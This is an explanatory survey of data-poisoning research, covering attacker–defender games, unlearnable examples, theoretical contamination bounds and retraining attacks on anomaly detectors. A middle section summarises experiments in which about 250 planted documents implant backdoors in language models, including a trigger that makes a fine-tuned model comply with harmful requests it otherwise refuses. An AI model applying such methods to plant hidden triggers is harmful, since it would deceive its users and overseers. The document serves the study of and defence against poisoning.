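*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker and the defender to two options each. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and exchange only model updates. The participants here are vehicles that learn to recognise falsified safety messages from other vehicles. The attacker controls some of the vehicles and changes some of their genuine messages to resemble falsified ones, but leaves the label "benign" in place. It later sends falsified messages with the same features. The defender looks for messages whose features don't fit their label, then relabels or removes them.

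In the game, the attacker decides whether to attack and the defender whether to defend, without seeing each other's choice. The rewards in the paper are probabilities of a successful attack, but larger invented numbers are easier to follow. Suppose an attack gains 10 against an undefended system and 2 against a defended one, and the defender loses the same amount. Attacking costs 4 and defending costs 3. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's:

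| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | −5, −2 | −3, 0 |
| Don't defend | −10, 6 | 0, 0 |

There is no pure equilibrium. If the defender defends, the attacker stays away, so the defender saves the 3, so the attacker returns. Defending reduces the attacker's gain by 8, and the formulas of Sagduyu and colleagues give the mixed equilibrium:

probability of attack = cost of defending / reduction = 3/8 = 0.375

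probability of defence = (undefended gain − cost of attacking) / reduction = (10 − 4)/8 = 0.75

If the attacker attacks with probability 0.375, the defender's expected payoff is 0.375 × (−5) + 0.625 × (−3) = −3.75 from defending and 0.375 × (−10) = −3.75 from not defending, so the defender can't gain by switching. If the defender defends with probability 0.75, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking is 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 6 = 0, the same as from not attacking.

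Each player's probability depends on the other player's costs. If the cost of attacking doubles to 8, the defender defends only a quarter of the time, but the attacker attacks as often as before and the defender still loses 3.75 on average. Raising the cost of attacking doesn't help the defender until it reaches 10, when attacks stop. Lowering the cost of defending to 1 does help, because the attacker then attacks an eighth of the time and the defender's average loss falls to 1.25.

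The game has a pure equilibrium outside a certain range of costs. The attacker attacks even a defended system if attacking costs less than 2, and the defender never defends if defending costs more than 8.

Moving first would help this defender. A company that visibly commits to defending all the time deters the attacker at a cost of 3. Committing to defend just over three quarters of the time also deters the attacker and costs about 2.25, compared with 3.75 when both players choose at once. In the zero-sum games above, announcing the equilibrium odds neither helped nor hurt the defender. Here, the attacker's costs don't benefit the defender, so both players can be better off, or at least no worse off, if the attack never happens.

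The mixed equilibrium is also fragile. At equilibrium the attacker earns 0 whether they attack or not, so they have no incentive to keep to 0.375. If they attack every time, they still earn 0, but a defender who keeps to 0.75 loses 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.25. Brückner and Scheffer list three conditions under which a learner can safely play a Nash equilibrium in a game that isn't zero-sum: the adversary must play it too, there must be only one equilibrium, and the adversary must know nothing about the model the learner has chosen. Ou and Samavi's filter game avoids this problem because it is zero-sum, so an exact equilibrium mixture limits the defender's average loss whatever the attacker does.

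### When the poisoner owns the data

A photographer may want to publish pictures without letting anyone train a model on them. One way is to turn them into unlearnable examples, by making changes that are too small to notice but leave the pictures nearly useless for training. Lu and colleagues consider it less realistic for an attacker to alter existing training data, since that usually means breaking into the defender's database. The owner of the pictures, however, can alter them legitimately.

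Mathematically, the owner is the attacker. They lead by publishing altered pictures, and the company that trains on them follows. The inner problem now contains only altered data:

choose changes δ to maximise L(D_v, w*), where w* minimises L(D_tr + δ, w)

*Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* proves that this game has a Stackelberg equilibrium if the losses are continuous and the weights come from a closed and bounded set. The loss needn't be convex, so the result covers neural networks. The theorem allows for training that stops slightly short of the best possible weights, and assumes the owner plans for whichever nearly optimal model would be worst for them. The equilibrium doesn't require randomisation, because the owner commits first.

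One earlier method makes training easier. It adds to the training pictures a faint pattern that correlates strongly with the label, so the network learns the pattern instead of what the pictures show. The network then fails on ordinary pictures, which don't contain the pattern.

The newer method trains a generator to produce changes that alter no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures classified 13.25 per cent of clean test pictures correctly, compared with 92.36 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for random guessing.

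That result assumes that the company trains in the ordinary way. If it uses adversarial training, which prepares a model for small changes to its inputs, accuracy recovers to 22.55 per cent when training allows for changes of up to 2 steps, and to 76.96 per cent with 4 steps. An owner who anticipates the 4-step version can limit accuracy to 52.79 per cent. In the Berkeley game, the defender chooses H before seeing the attacker's move. Here the company can collect the pictures now and choose H years later, while the owner can't recall copies that others have already made. The owner's changes would have to withstand every training method invented in the meantime. Lu and colleagues cite Radiya-Dixit and others, who criticise such protection for giving "a false sense of security".

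The protection also depends on altering nearly all the training data. With some earlier methods, it failed when as little as 10 per cent of the data was clean. The generator partly addresses this by quickly altering new pictures as the owner publishes them. A generator trained on 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 and applied to all of it still reduced accuracy to about 20 per cent. But it can't alter the pictures that a company gets from other people. A photographer therefore has little chance of making the company's model useless, though this may not matter to one who only wants their own pictures to contribute nothing.

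### What each side has to know

All these models give at least one player a lot of information:

| Model | Attacker's knowledge | Defender's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and Zhu | The training data and the full learning procedure | Unaware of the attack |
| Lu and colleagues | The training data, the model and the training procedure, but not the test data | Unaware of the attack |
| Ou and Samavi | The damage at each distance and the odds of each filter, but not the radius drawn | The damage curve and the expected amount of poison, but not its position |
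| Sagduyu and colleagues | Both players' costs and the success rates, but not the defender's choice | The same, but not the attacker's choice |
| Unlearnable examples | The pictures and the training method | Only the altered pictures |

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender assumes that the attacker knows the learning procedure. Assuming that the attacker also knows everyone else's training data goes further. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov made this stronger assumption in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* in 2012 and called it generally unrealistic, but pointed out that it gives a worst case.

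An attacker who lacks the training data can use similar data instead, and a substitute model can work too. Lu and colleagues tested poison designed for one kind of model on others. Poison designed for logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. Poison designed for the convolutional network lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by 1.47 points, nearly as much as poison designed for that network did. It lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 points from the attack designed for logistic regression. The theory describes a leader who finds the optimal move, but that attack wasn't optimal, even with full knowledge of a simple model.

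The defender's knowledge is harder to justify in the filter game. Ou and Samavi argue for simultaneous moves partly on the ground that the defender is unaware of the attack. Yet their algorithm needs the expected number of poisoned points and the damage each could do, which they estimated by running the optimal attack on the data. A company that trains on ordinary incoming mail would have to guess the number of poisoned points, and it could measure the damage only if it had a clean copy of its data to experiment on.

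## How much contamination defeats a learner?

A company rarely knows how much of its training data is poisoned, but it can ask how much poisoned data its learning procedure could tolerate. Published answers range from half the data to 250 documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The answers differ mostly because researchers count different things and define defeat differently.

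### What to count

Huang and colleagues limit the attacker either to inserting a few data points of any kind or to altering many points slightly. The insertion model suits a spammer, who can write any message but can get only a limited number into the training set.

The alteration model suits attacks on programs that monitor network traffic. Each data point there is a slice of time, so an attacker can't add one, but can send extra traffic during any slice. Huang and colleagues attacked a detector that learns what normal traffic looks like on a network with 54 links. Their attacker sends junk traffic during training to hide a later flood meant to knock out a service. The detector missed 3.67 per cent of such floods without poisoning, and 28 per cent when the junk raised average traffic by 10 per cent. Since this attacker may alter every data point, the share of contaminated points doesn't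 measure the size of the attack.

The measured amount of inserted poison also depends on how it is counted. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on neural networks, the poison equalled 3 per cent of the clean images but 2.9 per cent of the combined set. With text, one long document may contain more than ten short ones, so researchers often count tokens. Below, the contamination rate β is the poison's share of the combined set.

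Attackers may also have little control over labels. An outsider can usually create only harmful data, and a company that labels its mail by hand may label that data correctly. Barreno and colleagues assumed that every message planted in their attacks on SpamBayes would be labeled "spam". Huang and colleagues explain that users can be fooled into marking a scrambled legitimate message as spam, but seldom mark spam as legitimate. Malicious users of a web-mail service might do so on purpose.

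### A limit for every learner

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how much contamination any learner could tolerate, whatever its method. They used Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" model of learning, in which an unknown rule from a known class labels examples drawn from an unknown distribution. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, it finds a rule whose error on new examples from that distribution is below a chosen level ε.

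The attacker writes each training example with probability β, and otherwise the example is genuine. Kearns and Li let the attacker know the correct rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and they put no limit on its computing power.

A spam filter with only two candidate rules is enough to derive the bound. Suppose rule A classifies mail from one sender as spam, rule B classifies it as legitimate, and the rules agree on all other mail. The sender accounts for a share ε of genuine mail.

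1. If A is correct, the sender's genuine messages carry the label "spam" and make up (1 − β)ε of the training set.
2. The attacker plants messages from the same sender labelled "legitimate", which make up β of the training set.
3. If B is correct, the attacker does the reverse, so the genuine messages say "legitimate" and the planted ones say "spam".
4. The learner sees the same mixture in both cases if the planted messages are as common as the genuine ones:

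(1 − β)ε = β, so β = ε/(1 + ε)

At that rate, the learner can't tell from the data which rule is correct. Whichever label it gives the sender's mail, it has error ε in one of the two cases. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the amount of poisoned data grows in proportion.

To keep the learner's error from falling below 1 per cent, the attacker needs a β of 0.99 per cent. In a training set of 10,000 messages, that means 99 planted messages and 9,901 genuine ones, of which 99 come from the disputed sender. For an error of 10 per cent, β is 9.09 per cent, which means 909 planted messages and 909 genuine ones from the disputed sender. In both cases, the attacker has to plant one message for each genuine message from that sender, and can ignore the other genuine messages.

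In the worst case, an attacker whose poison equals 3 per cent of the clean data can force an error of 3 per cent on any learner. An attack of that size lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 percentage points. This is consistent with the bound, which applies to the best possible learner, because ordinary training can do worse.

Kearns and Li give a fast algorithm that reaches the bound for rules that depend only on how many features are present, such as "block any message with at least three words from this list". For rules that require a particular set of features, they show that getting close to the bound with a fast algorithm is at least as hard as improving on the best known approximation for set cover, a standard optimisation problem. A practical learner may therefore tolerate much less contamination than the bound allows.

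They also found a general way to make a fast learner tolerate some poison. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), if the original learner needs s clean examples, the modified one can tolerate a contamination rate of roughly log(s)/s. Ignoring constants, that is 0.7 per cent for a learner that needs 1,000 examples and 0.09 per cent for one that needs 10,000. At these rates, about one in every s samples of size s contains no poison, so a learner that trains on enough separate samples will eventually get a clean one.

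### Why the choice of input matters

Random mistakes are far less harmful than planted ones. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. A rule whose true error is e then disagrees with the labels at a rate of

η + e(1 − 2η)

When 20 per cent of labels are wrong at random, the correct rule disagrees with 20 per cent of the labels, and a rule with a 10 per cent error disagrees with 26 per cent. The correct rule still disagrees with the fewest labels, and the learner only needs more data to identify it. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that learning remains possible under random label noise because this ordering is preserved.

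Diochnos also considers a malicious attacker who can corrupt labels but can't change the inputs, and shows that minimising training error needs no more data against this attacker than against random noise. In the example of the disputed sender, an attacker with a β of 1 per cent who is given random messages to relabel could mislabel only about 1 per cent of the sender's mail, and the correct labels on the other 99 per cent would outnumber the false ones. Kearns and Li's attacker, by contrast, can put all the corrupted examples where the two rules disagree.

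The two-rule attack also fails if the attacker can only plant messages labelled "spam" and this limit is built into the learner. A single message from the disputed sender labelled "legitimate" then proves that rule B is correct, if all genuine labels are right. SpamBayes just counts words instead of making this inference, so the limit on labels gives it less protection than it could.

### Attackers who replace data, and estimates that break

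In Kearns and Li's model, the attacker writes a randomly selected subset of the examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares this with nasty noise, in which the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) describes the nasty-noise attacker as inspecting all the clean examples before deciding which to replace, and notes that the limit of ε/(1 + ε) still applies.

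The two-rule example in fact gives a stricter limit. The attacker can replace half of the disputed sender's genuine messages with oppositely labelled ones, which takes only ε/2 of the training set:

| Error the attacker wants to force | Share needed if chance picks the examples | Share needed if the attacker picks them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9.09% | 5% |

A spammer can't normally delete other people's mail, so nasty noise better describes an insider or someone who has broken into the database. For learners with limited computing time, how much harder nasty noise makes the task depends on the setting. Blanc and colleagues report a large difference between learners that must cope with every distribution of data and learners that face one fixed distribution.

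A more lenient standard counts a learner as defeated only when the attacker can push its estimate arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is the contamination rate at which this becomes possible. It approaches zero for the mean as the data set grows, and is one half for the median.

The median still moves at lower rates. If the attacker places all the poison above the genuine data, half of the combined set lies below the genuine data's quantile

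1 / (2(1 − β))

When β is 1 per cent, the median moves from the 50th percentile of the genuine data to the 50.5th. At 10 per cent it moves to the 55.6th, and at 40 per cent to the 83.3rd. A filter that relies on the median can therefore become useless well before the median breaks down in the technical sense.

### Aiming at a single input

A targeted attacker only needs the learner to get one input wrong, which can require changing far less training data than raising the overall error rate. Suppose 100 senders, rather than one, account for the disputed tenth of the mail, and the learner must learn each sender's label separately. In 10,000 messages, each of these senders has written ten. An attacker who can replace messages must replace 500 to make all 100 senders undecidable, but only five to do so for one. If the learner doesn't know which sender the attacker cares about, any of the 100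 could be the target of an attack on 0.05 per cent of the data.

Hanneke and others proved a general version of this in 2022. They count an input as an error if an attacker who targets it can make the learner get it wrong. If some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to d × β, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs the rules in the class can label in every possible combination. In the example, d is at least 100 because each sender can be labelled either way. For an indiscriminate attack, the corresponding error can be proportional to β alone.

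Wang, Levine and Feizi proposed a related rule in the same year, the lethal dose conjecture. They conjectured that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a learner that makes the best use of a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/n. For a task that requires 100 clean examples, this would be on the order of 100 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, and 10,000 in a set of a million. They proved the conjecture in several special cases.

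Real data contains much more clean evidence about some features than others. Huang and colleagues found that common words in SpamBayes have stable scores, but most words are so rare that a few planted messages can change their scores. For example, one word might appear in 2,000 legitimate messages and another in two, with neither appearing in spam. If an attacker plants 50 spam messages containing both words, spam then makes up 2.4 per cent of the messages with the common word and 96 per cent of those with the rare one.

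Poisoning a single rare word achieves little, because that word is unlikely to appear in the next message. But a typical message contains several rare words, so the Berkeley group planted messages containing a whole dictionary, which raised the scores of nearly all rare words at once. With relatively few planted messages, an ordinary spelling dictionary made the filter misclassify 10 per cent of legitimate mail, enough to make it unusable. A list of 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups did significantly more damage, because it included slang and common misspellings.

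### Two hundred and fifty documents

In earlier experiments on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge general corpus, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison because they are usually trained on more data.

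Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by varying the amount of clean data while keeping the number of planted documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the corpus, and they ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

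The planted documents were meant to teach the model a backdoor that made it produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of text the model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, where the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the standard training set for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest model. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, with no clear effect on the outcome. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training,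 after the models had trained on similar numbers of planted documents.

Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training from a saved copy of Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and again the attack's success depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

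The attack needed more poisoned examples, however, when many of them arrived in the same batch (the group of examples behind a single update of the model). Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that putting the examples into fewer batches reduces the number of these updates.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on selected examples of how it should respond. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. By the formula they fitted to the results, an 80 per cent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller set and 34 in the larger, though they warn that other formulas could fit about as well. They also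 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface. There, the language-switching backdoor passed 80 per cent success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

Other training choices had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. In the 1,000-example set for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack required 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and 90 at a sixteenth of that rate. Poisoned examples were most effective when they were spread evenly through fine-tuning, and mostly ineffective when they all came at the beginning.

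Backdoors weakened when training continued on clean data. In Pythia, all the attacks began with nearly perfect success rates, which then fell slowly and at different speeds depending on how the poisoned data was introduced. In the Llama experiments, further fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate almost to zero.

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger corpus offers more places to plant the same number of documents. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a typical pretraining corpus, by influencing Wikipedia. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model. But their evidence covers only simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and they didn't show that a pretraining backdoor survives the full training of a commercial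 assistant. Whether one would depends on how the stages of training interact.

### Damage to general quality

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison harms a model on ordinary text. They trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on clean and poisoned data, using gibberish or sudden switches to French as poison, at higher rates than in most work on backdoors. Then they compared the perplexity that each model assigned to clean text. The relative increase was roughly

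Δ ≈ C × βᵃ

where C and the exponent a depend on the size of the model and the progress of its training. The damage therefore depends on the contamination rate, and the exponent determines how quickly it shrinks when the rate falls.

Surprisingly, the exponent was not a whole number. In a simple theory it should be 2. A little poison moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to β. Clean training has already minimised the loss on clean data, so near that minimum the loss increases with the square of the movement. For instance, if the genuine scores average 10 and the poison sits at 100, the mean moves by about 90β. A β of 1 per cent adds 0.81 to the squared error, and a β of 2 per cent adds 3.24, four times as much. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth model of this kind cannot generally produce a fractional exponent.

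An exactly solvable model offers an explanation. In this model, the learner estimates many separate quantities, and each training example carries information about one of them. Extreme values are informative but rare, since a value exceeds t with probability t^(−q). The learner cuts off all values above a level τ. A higher cutoff preserves more of the genuine information but also lets each poisoned example do more damage, so the best cutoff balances the two.

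If each quantity has only a few clean examples, there isn't enough clean data to outweigh even one poisoned example, which moves the estimate by an amount proportional to τ. A lower β means that fewer quantities are hit, but each hit is just as bad. The total damage is then roughly

τ^(−q) + βτ²

and the best τ makes it proportional to β^(q/(q+2)). If each quantity has plenty of clean examples, the poison affects all of them but moves each only by about βτ. The damage is roughly

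(τ^(−(q−1)) + βτ)²

which is proportional to β^(2−2/q) at the best τ.

For q = 2, the damage is proportional to the square root of the contamination rate β when clean data is scarce, so cutting β to a hundredth reduces the damage to a tenth. When clean data is plentiful, the damage is proportional to β, and the same cut reduces it to a hundredth. Simulations of the model matched these exponents.

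The connection to real language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a finite time acts like a cutoff, because the model hasn't yet learned what takes longest to learn. Their argument relies on assumptions about the shape of the loss, which they support with measurements but don't prove. They also say that the observed law may not hold at very small contamination rates, and the rate in the backdoor experiment was only 0.00016 per cent.

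### Why a count in one case and a share in the other

The most likely explanation is that clean data directly counteracts poisoning that damages a language model's general quality, but not poisoning that plants a backdoor. Nearly every clean document trains the model on ordinary text, so adding more of them dilutes the first kind of poison. A backdoor affects what the model does after a trigger, and ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so even another billion of them would provide no direct evidence against it.

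In the example of the disputed sender, the attacker had to match the sender's genuine messages one for one. If the sender has never written before, the attacker only needs enough messages for the learner to pick up the pattern. That number depends on the learner. Teaching a learner to produce gibberish after a trigger took somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

The success of 250 documents doesn't violate Kearns and Li's bound, because they judge the learner on the distribution that the clean examples came from. At a β of 0.00016 per cent, the two-rule attack would affect fewer than two in a million inputs from that distribution. The backdoored models also behaved normally on text without the trigger. The harm comes when the attacker later supplies the trigger, and the bound doesn't cover errors on those inputs.

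The design of the fine-tuning experiments fits this explanation. Souly and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful requests with refusals and harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. They then enlarged the data set a hundredfold by adding harmless instructions. The refusals, which were the clean examples most relevant to the backdoor, therefore didn't increase with the rest, so the results don't show whether a hundred times as many refusals would have made the attack harder.

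Another of their experiments suggests that relevant examples matter a great deal. They took GPT-3.5 Turbo models that had learned to switch to German and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent, although thousands of unrelated examples had not prevented the backdoor from forming.

A lack of contradicting examples can't be the full explanation, because clean training without the trigger also weakened the backdoors when it came after the poison. Ordinary text teaches a model to continue sensibly after almost anything, which is at least indirect evidence against producing gibberish. A model may also lose things it learned earlier as it adjusts to new data, even if nothing contradicts them. Clean data mixed in with the poison had less effect, perhaps because the model kept encountering new poisoned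 examples.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution from their larger training sets. Souly and colleagues raise this possibility, and they can't exclude it from their main comparison because model size and data size increase together. But they also varied the amount of clean data while keeping model size fixed, fourfold for models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters and a hundredfold in fine-tuning. The attack worked about equally well regardless of the amount of clean data, so greater efficiency in larger models can't explain all of the results.

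The findings of Souly and colleagues are still in tension with the lethal dose conjecture, under which the tolerable number of poisoned examples should grow with the data set. But the conjecture describes what the best learner could achieve, and they trained their models in the ordinary way, with every planted document acting on the same model. A procedure that limits how much a small group of documents can influence the model might do better.

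A more direct test of the explanation would be to add clean documents in which ordinary text follows the trigger, and count how many are needed to cancel 250 poisoned ones. If a few hundred were enough, the relevant clean evidence would matter for backdoors much as it does for spam scores. A researcher who planted the backdoor could easily run this test, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't use the method as a defence.

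## What changes when the system keeps retraining?

A spammer who can only send messages still influences training if the company's filter retrains on incoming mail. The damage the spammer can do depends on which messages each new filter trains on and how long the company keeps them.

Companies retrain their spam filters because their mail changes. Huang and colleagues note that retraining can also be a defence, since what an attacker learned about the old filter may no longer hold. But they consider it perhaps the least understood part of learning against an adversary. Even if a company throws away all its old mail, the old filter has usually helped select or label the new mail. SpamBayes users, for example, may notice spam in their inbox and correct its label, but they are less likely to notice a legitimate message in the spam folder, so the next filter may train on that mistake.

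### A detector that follows its own mean

In a 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues worked out how retraining affects a simple intrusion detector. The detector represents each network event as a point, accepts every point within a distance R of the mean of its training data, and rejects the rest. After each round, it adds the accepted points to the training data and recomputes the mean. It would reject an extreme point before training on it, so a single point could not drag its mean arbitrarily far, as it could with the threshold filter.

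The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular intrusion. If the intrusion lies 4R from the mean, the mean has to move 3R towards it. In the first version of the model, the attacker knows everything about the detector and supplies all the data. The best place for a planted point is the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the mean to the intrusion. A point there is R away from the mean, so each round moves the mean by R times the new points' share of the total. If Mᵢ is the number of points after round i, the movement in radii is

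(Mᵢ − Mᵢ₋₁)/Mᵢ = 1 − Mᵢ₋₁/Mᵢ

The first round moves the mean by a full radius, because there is no earlier data to hold it back. Over T rounds the mean moves

D = T − (M₁/M₂ + M₂/M₃ + … + M_(T−1)/M_T)

Suppose the attacker plants one point in the first round and M points altogether. The T − 1 fractions in the bracket then multiply to 1/M, and their sum is smallest when they are all equal. The attacker therefore does best to multiply the total by the same factor in every round after the first, which gives

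D ≤ T − (T − 1) · M^(−1/(T−1))

and, solved for M,

M ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T−1)

To move the mean by three radii, the attacker needs at least this many points:

| Rounds | Points needed | Points planted in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 1, 2, 6, 18 |
| 5 | 16 | 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| 11 | 11 | 1 every time |

With more rounds, the bound falls towards e^(D−1), which is about 7.4 points for D = 3. The attacker can't succeed with that few, because points come in whole numbers and even ten points planted one at a time move the mean only 2.93 radii, short of the required 3.

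If the detector retrained only once, the attacker could not move the mean by more than one radius, even with a million planted points, because every point would have to lie within R of the original mean. An intrusion that needs a shift of three radii is therefore impossible for an attacker who can poison only one training run, but an attacker who can poison eleven runs can achieve it with just 11 points.

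Starting with no clean data favours the attacker, so Barreno and colleagues also give a bound for a detector that starts with N clean points. The first planted point moves the mean by R/(N + 1), the next by R/(N + 2), and so on. These movements add up to at most ln(1 + M/N) radii, so

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 clean points, the attacker needs about 1,700 attack points to move the mean by one radius and about 19,000 to move it by three. The number needed grows exponentially with the distance, which seems to favor the defender.

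Keeping every data point protects the detector. Once it has 20,000 points, a new one can move the mean by at most 1/20,000 of a radius, whoever sent it. But as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the detector also adapts less and less to normal changes in the data, although adapting is the reason for retraining it.

### Forgetting old data

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied the same detector with a limited memory. It keeps n points, and each new point replaces an old one. If the detector drops a point at random, each planted point moves the mean by R/n on average, however long the attack has been going on. After i planted points, the expected movement is

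D = i/n

The difference from a detector that keeps everything is enormous over long distances but small over short ones. With 1,000 clean points at the start, the attacker needs approximately:

| Movement in radii | Detector keeps everything | Detector keeps 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 22 million | 10,000 |

Other rules for dropping points don't help much. Kloft and Laskov consider a detector that drops its oldest point just as insecure. By a rough calculation it is worse, because the attacker's points first replace clean ones near the original mean. After n planted points, all the clean data is gone and the mean has moved about 1.7 radii rather than 1.

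Another rule is to drop the stored point nearest to the new one, which should preserve variety in the data. For each stored point, the attacker must then find the best position for a new point that would replace it. In simulations with 100 stored points, the mean still moved in proportion to the number of planted points. It moved faster when the data had more dimensions, and with many dimensions this rule was less secure than dropping points at random.

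Kloft and Laskov ran a realistic test with web requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 types of exploit from Metasploit, a security-testing program. With 250 stored requests and full control over new data, the attacker never had to plant more than about 88 requests, or 35 per cent of the number stored. The exploits were already close to normal traffic. In a related experiment with 1,000 stored requests, the typical exploit of each type lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. At these distances, the table shows almost no benefit from keeping everything. The exponential bound is correct, but it offers little protection against intrusions that already look nearly normal.

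*Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue dissertation, similarly estimates the smallest number of planted samples an attacker should expect to need against other anomaly detectors, including a support vector machine trained on a single class of data. Operators can then judge whether a detector is robust enough to use.

### When most of the traffic is genuine

Real attackers rarely supply all the data. Kloft and Laskov therefore let each new point come from the attacker with probability ν and from ordinary users otherwise. If the mean has moved D radii from its original position, a planted point pulls it further away with a strength of 1, while a genuine point pulls it back with an average strength of D. The pulls balance when

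ν = (1 − ν)D, or D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the traffic can therefore move the mean by no more than about 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. At 10 per cent the limit is 0.11 radii, and moving the mean by three radii would take 75 per cent of the traffic. This is a stronger guarantee than the exponential bound, because more time no longer makes up for a small share of the traffic. For the 20 exploit types, the attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov think that supplying this much could be too expensive on a highly visible site, though it may not be on a quiet one.

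The calculation assumes that the detector trains on every genuine point. In practice, a detector that has moved far enough rejects some genuine traffic, which then no longer pulls the mean back. Kloft and Laskov handle this with a safeguard. If the detector rejects more than a share α of genuine points, it returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. The limit on the movement then becomes

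D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For ν = 5 per cent and α = 0.5 per cent, this is 0.058, hardly more than before. They also simulated an attack with an exploit against Microsoft's web server. The theory predicted the attacker would need 15.2 per cent of the traffic. The attack failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16 per cent.

Both limits rely on genuine traffic keeping the same average throughout. But a company retrains because that average may change, and the proof doesn't cover an attacker who pushes the average in a direction it is already drifting. Kloft and Laskov also count an attack that triggers the safeguard as a failure, since the intrusion doesn't get through, but an attacker who wants the detector to become outdated might trigger it on purpose.

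### Poisoning a network over several weeks

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a more complicated case in detail, the poisoned network-traffic detector. The detector monitors Abilene, a 12-node backbone network in the United States, by measuring the traffic on its links every five minutes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a few patterns that account for most of the variation across the links. The detector treats these patterns as normal and raises an alarm if too much of the traffic doesn't fit them. A flood of traffic along one route would usually trigger an alarm.

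PCA finds the patterns with the largest variance, so bursts of junk traffic on that route during training shift the learned normal patterns towards that route. A later flood there looks like ordinary variation. In this way, an attacker who added 10 per cent to the traffic in a single week could hide 28 per cent of later floods.

That attacker could see the traffic on the link where the junk entered the network and adjust the junk accordingly. Huang and colleagues describe two other attackers from the same study. One knows nothing about the traffic and adds junk at random. The other knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker could know this, but the case shows how effective the attack could be at most.

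Because an increase of 10 per cent in one week might attract attention, the researchers tried a slower attack, which they named Boiling Frog after the folk tale about a frog in gradually heated water. The company retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything the current detector flags as abnormal. The attacker starts with a little junk traffic and increases it by a fixed percentage each week. Most of the junk passes the current detector and becomes training data for the next one, which then lets slightly more through.

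One study tested weekly increases of 1, 2, 5 and 15 per cent in the amount of junk. Over 20 weeks, the amount grows by a factor of 1.2 at 1 per cent, 2.7 at 5 per cent and 16 at 15 per cent. At 5 or 15 per cent, the detector missed significantly more floods within a few weeks. The slower increases took many weeks to have the same effect but were harder to notice.

An attacker's influence can carry over from one week to the next even though the detector keeps no data from earlier weeks, because the old detector filters the traffic that the new one trains on. The moving-mean detector had the same weakness, since it also filtered its own training data.

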